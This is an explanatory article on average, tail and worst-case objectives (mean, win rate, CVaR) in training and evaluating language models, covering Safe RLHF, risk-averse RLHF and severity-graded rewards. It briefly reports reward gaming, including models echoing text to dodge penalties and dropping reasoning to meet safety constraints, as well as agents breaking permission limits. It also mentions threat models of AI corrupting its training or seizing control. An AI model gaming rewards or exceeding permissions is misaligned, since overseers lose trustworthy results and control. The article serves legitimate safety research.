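# Average-case versus worst-case objectives in training and evaluating language models

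## What average, tail and worst-case criteria measure

Developers turn a large language model into an assistant by training it further on judgments of its responses, and they test the result on many more responses. Both steps need a rule for combining thousands of scores into one number, usually the average. An average-case objective is the expected score over a fixed distribution of prompts and sampled responses. A worst-case objective is the score on the worst input, group or distribution in a stated set. A tail objective falls between the two, averaging only the lowest-scoring fraction of outcomes. The idea comes largely from finance.

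The choice of criterion matters most when failures are rare and severe. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations can still have an excellent average score. Researchers disagree about whether to target such failures directly in training or to keep training on averages and deal with the failures some other way.

### How a language model gets a score

Scoring starts with a distribution of prompts, D, that represents the requests the model will receive in use. The model is a policy, π, that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Because the model samples from these probabilities, the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

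The score usually comes from a second model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on suitable text. The tuned model then writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and people mark which response in each pair they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, r(x,y), which scores each response y to a prompt x, with higher scores for better responses. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is exp r(x,y₁) / (exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance.

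Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the policy to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from D and responses from π. The second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. For each response the charge is β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference costs about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the policy from over-optimizing the reward model and preserves the quality of its language, according to Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*.

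Both terms are averages. If one response in a hundred scores 50 points below the rest, the expected reward drops by half a point, the same drop as if every response scored half a point lower.

A variant called Safe RLHF uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harmfulness, with higher costs meaning more harm. Training maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. Chittepu and colleagues object that a limit on average cost guarantees nothing about the tail. For example, if 99 responses in 100 have a cost of −1 and the last has a cost of 50, the mean cost is −0.49, and the policy satisfies a limit of zero.

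### Summing up the same scores in different ways

Two hypothetical models each produce 1,000 responses. Model A scores 8 on 990 of them and −50 on the other 10. Model B scores 7 on all 1,000. In the table, the risk level α is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, that a tail measure covers.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 7.42 | 7 |
| Win rate against the other model | 99% | 1% |
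| Value at risk, α = 0.1 | 8 | 7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 2.2 | 7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | −50 | 7 |
| Minimum | −50 | 7 |

A has a slightly higher mean. The mean depends on how bad the ten failures are. If they scored −5,000 instead of −50, A's mean would fall to about −42.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines it as the probability of winning a comparison, averaged over prompts and over responses from both models. The 99% in the table assumes a judge who always picks the higher-scoring response. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would pick A about 72% of the time, because a response with a one-point lead sometimes loses. With either judge, making the ten failures a hundred times worse would not change the win rate, because each failure already counts as a loss and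 cannot count as more than one.

Average reward and win rate are more closely related than this suggests. Zhang and Ranganath note that under the Bradley–Terry assumption, average reward is a win rate on the log-odds scale plus a constant. Here A's log-odds of winning are +1 on 990 responses and −57 on 10, which average to 0.42, the gap between the two means. The mean score therefore reflects the severity of losses, which the ordinary win rate leaves out.

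In OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared unlabelled work by AI models and human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Other experts then graded the severity of GPT-5's losses, most often as "acceptable but subpar". About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, meaning the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if someone had used it, such as a wrong diagnosis. The headline win rate counts these losses the same as the subpar ones.

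A quantile marks a position in the sorted scores. The value at risk at level α is the lowest score such that at least a fraction α of responses score that or less. At α = 0.1, A's value at risk is 8, because failures make up only 1% of its responses, so A beats B. At α = 0.01, it drops to −50. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) points out a weakness familiar in engineering, that value at risk ignores the size of everything beyond the threshold.

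Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem by averaging the scores within the worst fraction α of responses. A's worst 100 responses are ten at −50 and ninety at 8, which average 2.2. For any α of at least 0.01, A's CVaR is 8 − 0.58/α, where 0.58 is the 58-point drop times its 1% frequency. This equals B's 7 when α = 0.58, so A scores higher only if the "tail" includes more than 58% of all responses.

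Chaudhary and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of all scores at or below the value at risk, as do Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. This definition works for continuous scores but can fail when many outcomes tie, as *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) illustrates. For A at α = 0.1, the value at risk is 8 and every response scores 8 or less, so the "tail" includes all 1,000 responses and has a mean of 7.42. The discrete formula in *Beyond Expected Values*, by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), averages the ten failures with only enough 8s to fill the worst tenth, which gives 2.2. The optimization formula that Liu and colleagues use for training gives the same result. The problem mainly affects pass/fail benchmarks, where almost all scores tie, because reward models rarely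 produce exact ties.

The minimum is the worst score. It ignores frequency, so a model whose worst score is −50 gets the same minimum whether that score occurs once in a million responses or ten times in a thousand. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so the minimum over all possible responses would be very low for any model. The minimum is therefore informative only over a stated set, such as a finite sample or a list of inputs.

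Most of these measures belong to one family. Chittepu and colleagues describe the mean and CVaR as weighted averages of the same quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, while CVaR puts all its weight on the worst fraction α. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α shrinks. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much ordinary behavior should count.

### Responses, prompts, groups and attackers

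A "worst case" also depends on what varies. The table lists A's ten failures but not where they came from, which matters as much as α does.

The simplest thing to vary is the sampled response to a single prompt. Suppose the 1,000 responses are ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and the ten failures fall on ten different prompts. The worst tenth for each prompt is then a single response, which scores −50 on those ten prompts and 8 on the other 90. The average over prompts is 2.2, the same as before.

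If all ten of A's failures instead fall on one prompt, which it gets wrong every time, the ranking depends on how CVaR at α = 0.1 is calculated. Taking the worst tenth of responses to each prompt gives −50 for that prompt and 8 for the other 99. The average over prompts is then 7.42, and A beats B. Taking the worst tenth of all 1,000 responses pooled together gives 2.2 again, and B beats A.

Published methods differ in whether they take the tail across prompts or within each one. Chaudhary and colleagues rank a whole batch of responses together, across prompts. Liu and colleagues present their method as a formal statement of that earlier one, but they take the tail for each prompt and then average. Trinh and colleagues, working on planning algorithms, warn that an average of conditional values at risk (CVaRs) generally differs from the CVaR of the pooled mixture. Per-prompt tails can reveal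 that a model's responses to the same prompt vary widely in quality, but they can miss consistent failures on a few prompts.

A CVaR computed on scores pooled across prompts depends on the reward model's scores being comparable across prompts, which the comparison data alone do not establish. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences within a prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change the fit to the human comparisons. It also does not change the ranking of two policies by mean score, because both means shift equally. But it can move that prompt into or out of the pooled tail.

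Some tests vary responses and prompts together. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated run and every variant in a family, the five averaged 85.8%. On the most lenient score, which allows retries, all five reached 100%. These scores are roughly a mean, a minimum and a maximum over the same behavior. Each family grew from a question that at least one model had already failed, so the size of the gap between scores may not be typical of everyday use.

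The third thing that can vary is the grouping, which may be by people, profession or data source. Suppose A's ten failures all fall on one group of users who account for 20 of the 1,000 responses. That group's average is −21, and B is clearly the better model for them. If the failures are instead split evenly between two groups of 500 responses, both groups average 7.42 and A stays ahead. A worst-group score is still an average within each group, so it depends on how the groups are defined. Distributionally robust optimization generalizes the idea by training against the worst distribution in a stated "uncertainty set". The GDPval results also differ by group. The strongest models came close to parity with experts in government and retail tasks, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors.

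The evaluation changes more with an adversary, who chooses the inputs instead of drawing them from D. If one prompt reliably triggers A's failure, an attacker who finds it gets −50 every time, even though A fails only 1% of the time under D. If the failures are random, an attacker who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. B scored 7 on the sampled responses, but a determined search might find an input on which it scores below −50.

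Evaluations of AI agents, systems that take actions with software tools, often measure different sources of variation separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures variation across repeated runs of the same task under "consistency" and variation across reworded instructions under "robustness". It excludes adversarial attacks, so an agent could score well on both measures and still be easy to attack.

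### Training, evaluation and release

Developers use criteria to train a model, to evaluate it, and to decide whether to release it. These criteria can differ. For example, a company might train on average reward, compare versions by win rate, and refuse to release any version that produces a seriously harmful response in testing.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend a split of this kind. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time would look fine in the average. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

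Their safety score is nevertheless an expected value, so a release rule based on it can be strict and still test only an average. The score equals 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits high-severity violations on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits low-severity violations on 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same product and adds that severity in agents is commonly heavy-tailed, with mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. A scale that weights the worst violations only four times as heavily as the mildest cannot capture such a tail.

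Training can also work against evaluation when the two use different criteria. Suppose a developer trains on mean score, then blocks the release of model A because of its ten failures. Fixing all ten would raise the mean by 0.58 points. Raising each of the other 990 responses by 0.6 points would raise it slightly more, so if that is easier, further training will tend to do that and leave the failures in place. The opposite mismatch also causes problems. If a developer trains for the tail and ends up with model B, it will lose 99% of its comparisons with A.

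## The case for optimizing the average

Judging a model on its average performance loses little if each mistake is small and developers can correct a bad pattern before much harm builds up. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the model.

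When each bad decision does little harm, developers do not have to anticipate tricky inputs and can train on whatever inputs arrive. If the inputs change, the model does badly until developers retrain it, but the total harm in the meantime stays small.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the total outcome, and let k be the latency, the number of decisions the model makes before training catches up with new data. The model's shortfall is how much worse it does than a model that does what its developers intend. The goal is for the total shortfall over T decisions to grow no faster than ρk√T. If T grows a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold, so the permitted shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Ordinary gradient training achieves a bound of this kind when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss is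 not convex, and Christiano offers only heuristic reasons to expect something similar. The argument also assumes that the training signal measures the value of each decision correctly.

The bound is informative only if ρk, the damage a model could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Because k counts decisions, heavy use raises it. A chatbot that answers a million requests a day and is retrained once a month has a latency of about 30 million decisions.

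Much of a chatbot's work plausibly meets the condition, since a clumsy email or a dull summary does no lasting harm. Dangerous medical advice does not, because a patient may act on it before developers can retrain the model. Christiano's definition also excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people. Daniel Ziegler, who led adversarial training research at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks this exclusion is broad. In an interview by Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he said that a very intelligent system with any ability to influence the world could probably cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a small number of actions.

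Christiano warns that even a low-stakes world could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. A tail objective would not obviously help, because if evaluators cannot tell that a change is harmful, it gets a good score and never enters the tail.

### Putting the disaster in the score

Expected utility theory offers a broader defense of averages that applies at any level of stakes. It tells a decision-maker to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory allows people to be strongly averse to disasters, as long as the values they assign to outcomes reflect that aversion. On this view, someone who dislikes model A's ten failures in 1,000 responses should give each failure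 a lower score and keep using the mean.

Suppose model A scores 8 on 99% of responses and fails on the rest, while model B scores 7 on all of them. If each failure scores s, A's mean is 7.92 + 0.01s. A's mean is still higher than B's when s = −50, the two are equal when s = −92, and B's is higher when s is below that. The rarer the failures, the lower they must score to bring A's mean down to B's. If A fails on one response in 10,000, the break-even score is −9,992.

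The scores also represent how much risk someone would accept. Someone who values a failure at −50 would accept up to a 1-in-58 risk of it to raise a score from 7 to 8. Someone who refuses a 1-in-100 risk for the same gain values a failure at less than −92. On this account, switching to CVaR because −50 "feels too lenient" would leave the score wrong and add a second error.

The formal support for optimizing the average comes from a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states it, preferences over uncertain outcomes satisfy four axioms if and only if they amount to maximizing the expectation of some numerical score. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a version for language models. If a developer's preferences over models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, there is a score r(x,y) such that the developer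 always prefers the model with the higher total of π(y|x)·r(x,y) over all prompts x and responses y, where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving response y to prompt x. The score r includes how much each prompt matters.

The axioms are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four major challenges to expected utility theory, including risk aversion and goods that people cannot trade off against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function can encode only goals without such conflicts. A developer who thinks no number of better emails could make up for a death cannot express that view with a finite penalty, because enough better emails will always outweigh it.

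### How CVaR rankings reverse

CVaR violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same third possibility into two options never changes which is better. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example. An agent has a 90% chance of scoring 2 immediately. Otherwise, it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

| | Plan to take the sure 0 | Plan to gamble |
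|---|---|---|
| Outcomes seen from the start | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) |
| CVaR at the start, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Outcomes once at the choice | 0 (100%) | 1 (90%), −2 (10%) |
| CVaR at the choice, α = 0.1 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean at the start | 1.8 | 1.87 |
| Mean at the choice | 0 | 0.7 |

At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is the whole branch that leads to the choice, and the gamble has the higher average within that branch. Once the agent reaches the choice, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes contains only the −2. An agent that recomputes CVaR at each step therefore plans to gamble and then backs out, while an agent that maximizes the mean prefers the gamble both times.

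Something similar can happen when developers compute CVaR over responses pooled from many prompts. The easy prompts correspond to the 90% chance of a 2, and adding or removing them can change which of two behaviors ranks higher on a hard prompt.

Gagne and Dayan describe ways to avoid the reversal over time while still using CVaR. One commits the agent to its original plan by adjusting α along the way, here from 0.1 at the start to 1 at the choice. Another takes, at each step, the CVaR of the next step's CVaR. This nesting makes the agent's choices consistent, but its caution compounds. In a longer version of the example, the nested agent accepts a sure −4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of −5.

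Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, cite a more general result about "coherent" risk measures, which satisfy four standard conditions. Among those that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the mean and the maximum cost can be broken down into step-by-step evaluations of the same kind. Consistency over time is therefore a reason to prefer the average to CVaR, but not to the strict worst case. Shapiro and Li also show that if no other policy is uniformly better than a given policy, one can construct later-stage criteria under which the given policy stays optimal, so whether a plan counts as inconsistent depends partly on the criteria chosen for its later stages.

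The problem is probably modest for chatbots, because training scores whole responses and the finished model does not recompute its objective partway through an answer. An agent that keeps re-planning with CVaR over a long task is more exposed.

### The cost of estimating a mean

The mean also uses every sample, while CVaR at α = 0.01 depends on only ten of 1,000 responses. With 1,000 responses from model A, an estimate of its mean would typically be off by about 0.18 points, and an estimate of its CVaR at α = 0.1 by about 1.8. Making the second error as small as the first would take 100 times as many responses.

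That comparison overstates the mean's advantage. Models A and B differ by 0.42 points on the mean and 4.8 points on CVaR, so CVaR has a larger error but also a larger difference to detect. The two estimates are about equally good for telling these models apart.

The mean also becomes hard to estimate when disasters are rare and get the extreme scores that expected utility theory requires. Suppose A fails once in 10,000 responses and each failure scores the break-even −9,992. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain no failure about 90% of the time, and reducing the typical error in the mean to 0.1 points would take about a million responses. Shapiro and Li make the general point that an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently extreme outcome can move the mean by any amount. CVaR has the same weakness, while value at risk barely moves.

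### What comparisons leave out

Someone also has to choose a score like −92, and ordinary preference data provide almost no basis for the choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that leads by 5 points has a 99.3% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 10 has a 99.995% chance. At break-even, B's answer leads A's failure by 99 points, but in practice the preference data would look the same if the lead were 10.

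A developer could distinguish a 5-point lead from a 10-point lead by repeating the comparison and counting how often the lower-scored response wins, which is about one time in 150 for the 5-point lead and one in 22,000 for the 10-point lead. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. Training also does little to widen a 5-point lead, because each comparison moves the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the reward model gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 50% when the scores tie and 0.7% at a 5-point lead.

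When one response beats a second and the second beats a third, the gaps add up, so chains of comparisons can widen the range of scores. But the length of a chain reflects how reliably people can tell neighboring responses apart, which may have little to do with harm. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the better response in both cases, so the formula scores the two improvements as equally large.

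They also prove that no training algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from such comparisons alone. For example, two models may differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better answer on one. Two developers can agree on which answers are better but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, even though one of them preferred the other model. The result also applies to averaging the learned scores and to counting wins.

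Whitfill and Slocum keep the average as the objective but change the training data. They asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs. Giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer per item than making a plain comparison. In a small test with models that differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts picked the model the labeler preferred 90% of the time, against 83% for training on comparisons. In a more realistic test, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each case by the stated amount, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on payment amounts did worse on style.

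These results support asking people how much a difference matters, but they are weaker evidence about disasters. One of the dataset's high-value pairs compares a full answer about data structures with a spreadsheet error message. The payments were also hypothetical, and nobody has shown that a labeler can put a sensible price on a one-in-10,000 catastrophe. Asking for more detail can even hurt when the goal is to estimate a ranking. *When Less Is More* (2025) finds that reducing graded comparisons to wins and losses can significantly improve such estimates, though it notes that this may lose information about the strength of preferences.

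### Rewards that grade severity

Some developers now make the reward depend directly on how severe a violation is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model scores a response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and another scores its compliance with safety policy on the same scale, giving minor violations intermediate scores and severe ones 0. The reward is the product of the two scores.

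OpenAI compared this approach with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with this approach was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Across OpenAI's experiments, the remaining failures were also less severe. The two training methods differed in more than the grading of severity, so the comparison cannot show how much the grading contributed.

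The lowest score a product of this kind can give is 0, and it gives that score both to detailed help with a weapon and to a perfectly safe answer that is no use to anyone. Suppose A's ordinary answers earned 0.8 and B's earned 0.7. Even if every failure scored 0, A would have the higher mean until it failed on 12.5% of prompts. This reward distinguishes mild violations from serious ones, but it cannot make one disaster outweigh a hundred small improvements.

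Other recent rewards also limit how much worse one bad output can score than another. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) subtracts 3.0 for clinically contraindicated output and 1.5 for underestimating a patient's urgency, then clips the total to a fixed range. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a rubric that scores responses from 1 to 5 by how fully they carry out a harmful request. A requested slur and working malware can both receive a 5 because the rubric doesn't account for consequences.

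Large penalties also create practical problems. In *RLNVR* (2025), several overlapping penalties for faults such as repetition and empty answers overwhelmed positive rewards of about 0.1 to 0.8. The model learned to echo familiar text because that was the safest way to avoid losing points. The developers cut the penalties by 60–75% and now advise keeping the maximum total penalty below half the typical reward. That advice is hard to reconcile with a score of −92, although a penalty that applies only to rare disasters would not affect ordinary answers in the same way. Models can also find ways around a penalty. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, deducts 0.6 for an empty reasoning trace because a model might otherwise drop its reasoning to satisfy the safety constraints more easily.

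A modest penalty can still greatly reduce violations when they are common and easy to check. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks that limited what they were allowed to do, with automatic checks to detect any violation. Agents rewarded only for completing tasks finished safely in 25.0% of attempts under restricted permissions, down from 72.9% before training. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for any violation raised the figure to 91.7%, and the agents also did more authorized work than the original model. The penalty was the same for every violation, so the improvement did not depend on penalizing severe violations more heavily.

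### Safe RLHF and the offsetting problem

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) moves harm out of the reward and into a constraint. It first states the constraint in worst-case form, so that no response to any prompt can have a cost above zero. Standard reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce that, so the paper replaces it with a limit on the average, E[cost] + d ≤ 0, where developers can raise d to demand more safety.

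Training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase expected reward minus λ times expected cost. The other raises the weight λ when average cost is above the limit and lowers it when average cost is below. The method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. After three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, the share of responses that human raters marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Researchers also added new attack prompts from the second round onward, so the constraint does not account for the whole drop.

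The cost model learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons and from labels that mark each response as safe or harmful. The labels set zero as the boundary between the two, but a harmful response's distance above zero is still a poor measure of how much damage it would do.

An average limit also allows safe answers to offset harmful ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a safe response has a cost of −10 and a harmful one +5, so a policy could give two harmful answers for every safe one and still meet an average limit of zero. They also tested a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

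Defenders of Safe RLHF can reply that the limit was too loose. Raising d does reduce the share of harmful answers the limit allows, as the table shows for answers with a cost of −10 or +5.

| Limit on mean cost | Largest share of harmful answers that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| −5 | 33% |
| −9 | 6.7% |
| −9.85 | 1% |

The tighter limits also reject good models. A model whose answers all have a cost of −5 produces nothing harmful but fails a limit of −9. To meet that limit, it would have to make safe answers even safer, perhaps by refusing more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that training doesn't guarantee a model will meet the limit developers choose. Several later methods replace the constraint, but Peng and colleagues' fix still uses an average. They count every safe answer as zero cost, so that it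 can't offset a harmful one.

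## The case for optimizing the worst fraction of outputs

A tail objective leaves most good answers out of the calculation, so they can't make up for harmful ones. It also depends less on the exact scores given to disasters. For example, model A scores 8 on 99% of responses and fails on the other 1%, while model B always scores 7. A has a lower mean than B only if each failure scores below −92, but it has a lower CVaR at α = 0.1 if each failure scores below −2.

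Learned reward models can express a 10-point gap between a good answer and a disaster much more easily than a 100-point gap. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) used two reward models whose scores ran from about −7 to 7 and from about −10 to 10, so a 100-point gap would not fit on either scale.

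A defender of average-case objectives can reply that α is just a penalty in another form. At α = 0.1, each of A's failures counts ten times as much as it does in the mean, and someone still has to choose that weight. Liu and colleagues concede that no field that uses CVaR seems to have an accepted way to choose α. Energy studies, for example, often try several values between 0.1 and 0.01.

### A threshold that moves with the model

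A formula from finance gives CVaR without sorting the responses:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of {η − E[(η − Z)₊]/α}

Here Z is the score of a random response, and η is a threshold. The term (η − Z)₊ is the shortfall, the number of points by which a response falls below the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The table covers several thresholds for model A at α = 0.1, with failures scoring −50.

| η | Average shortfall | η − shortfall/α |
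|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | −50 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.58 | −6.8 |

The maximum is 2.2, which matches the CVaR found by averaging A's worst 100 responses in 1,000. For model B, the best threshold and the CVaR are both 7.

Raising η by one point adds one point to the expression and subtracts the share of responses below η, divided by α. At α = 0.1, the amount subtracted is 0.1 while η is under 8, because only 1% of A's responses fall short, and 10 once η is above 8, because every response does. The best threshold is therefore 8, the value at risk, which is the score that separates the tail from the other responses. At α = 0.01, the amounts added and subtracted are equal between −50 and 8, so every η in that range gives the same answer, −50.

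In training, the algorithm learns the threshold η along with the policy. Responses that score above η push it up and responses that score below it pull it down, until about a fraction α of responses fall below it. The policy's reward for each response is η minus 1/α times the amount by which its score falls short of η. Responses above η have no shortfall, so they all receive the same reward, however good they are, and a brilliant answer can't make up for a terrible one.

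For any fixed η, the CVaR objective is an ordinary average of a transformed score. But the right η is the quantile that defines the tail, and it rises as the policy improves. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) shows mathematically that CVaR is not linear in the policy, because this quantile depends on the policy. A developer therefore can't reproduce CVaR training by rewriting the reward once at the start.

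### How few samples reach the tail

At α = 0.01, a batch of 512 responses contains about five from the tail, and getting 512 tail responses would take about 51,200 responses. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a loss of sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α. Noise adds to the problem. Liu and colleagues' upper bounds on the squared error of their training updates grow with 1/α² and are 100 times larger at α = 0.01 than at α = 0.1.

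A larger α requires fewer samples but dilutes rare failures. Suppose A fails on only one response in 10,000. At α = 0.1, its tail contains 999 ordinary responses for every failure, and its CVaR is 7.94, above B's 7. At α = 0.001, its CVaR drops to 2.2, but a batch of 512 would contain no failure about 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues train at α = 0.1 and above, and Chaudhary and colleagues compare settings from 0.2 to 0.4. Their results concern the worse part of ordinary behavior and provide little evidence about disasters that occur once in 10,000 responses.

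Training can waste fewer samples if the model learns caution only where it is needed. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) reasons that many situations call for no special caution, and so builds a policy from a risk-neutral part and an adjustable part. In mazes, a lunar-landing game and simulated robots, this method learned cautious behavior where other methods failed to learn anything reasonable.

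### Why risk-averse training starts with full batches

Training on the tail from the start can fail for a different reason, which Greenberg and colleagues illustrate with a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where, 20% of the time, a guard takes points, 32 on average. A longer route around the zone has a worse mean score but a better CVaR.

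At α = 0.05, the worst runs are those that met the guard or never reached the target. The algorithm discards all other runs, including any that took the long way around, so it never learns the route it is supposed to find. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

Learning can also stop completely. The standard method weights each tail run by its return minus the tail threshold. In the maze, up to 90% of runs reach neither the target nor the guard, and all of them get the same low return. The threshold then equals that return, every weight is zero, and the policy doesn't change. Greenberg and colleagues prove that with 400 runs per batch, α = 0.05 and a quarter of runs tied at the bottom, the chance of escaping this state within a million updates is below one in ten million. Reward models for text rarely give exact ties, so a chatbot probably wouldn't freeze this way, but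 it could still miss good strategies that never appear among its worst answers.

Their remedy is to begin with the ordinary average and lower α gradually. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted this schedule to language models in a method called risk-averse RLHF, which works as follows:

1. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so good responses are common from the outset.
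2. In each iteration, the model completes a batch of prompts, and a fixed reward model scores the completions. The usual KL penalty applies.
3. For an initial period, every completion in the batch contributes to the update.
4. The algorithm then drops the highest-scoring completions, removing more of them at a constant rate until only the lowest fraction α remains. With a batch of 512 and α = 0.2, the final updates would use the 103 lowest.

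The length of the initial full-batch period mattered little. At α = 0.4, the average reward was 1.62 with one full-batch iteration and 1.57 with 30. In both cases the batch kept shrinking until 95% of the way through training, so the change was gradual even with only one full-batch iteration. Starting from a fine-tuned model may also have helped.

### Results on film reviews and toxic text

In their main test, Chaudhary and colleagues gave a model the opening of a film review and rewarded it for finishing the review positively. They used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The tail score in the table is the average reward on the most negative openings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written text, so lower is better.

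| | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tail score | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-J tail score | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| GPT-J perplexity | 22.1 | 23.0 |

The tail scores improved, while perplexity got slightly worse. Each GPT-2 result comes from three training runs, and the tail scores have standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the gap of 0.72 is suggestive but not conclusive. The GPT-J comparison uses a single run that covered 70% of the training data before reaching a 24-hour limit. Two toxicity tests with GPT-2 provide stronger evidence. On the harder prompts, the non-toxicity score rose from 1.69 to 2.06 in one test and from 2.56 to 2.83 in the other, with standard deviations below 0.08.

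This "tail" consists of difficult prompts, though, not the model's worst outputs. A model could do better on difficult prompts on average and still produce an occasional terrible completion. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to more aggressive changes to the model, which might also explain part of the gain. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker KL penalty might therefore achieve some of the same improvement. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 similarly raised both average reward, from 1.57 to 1.76, and perplexity, from 46.3 to 48.6.

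The task is also a strange model of safety, because a completion can improve the sentiment score even if the review no longer makes sense. One opening calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model's completion.

### One policy for many risk levels

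A value of α that suits medical advice may make a creative-writing assistant needlessly cautious. Chaudhary and colleagues' method requires a separate model for each value. Liu and colleagues instead train a single policy that takes α as an input alongside the prompt, an approach they call risk-conditioned RLHF.

Each round of training draws a batch of prompts and assigns each one a random α. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a second network predicts the threshold η for that prompt and α. The responses' scores then update both networks through the CVaR formula. When Liu and colleagues trained separate models for each α, this procedure in most cases beat selecting the lowest-scoring responses.

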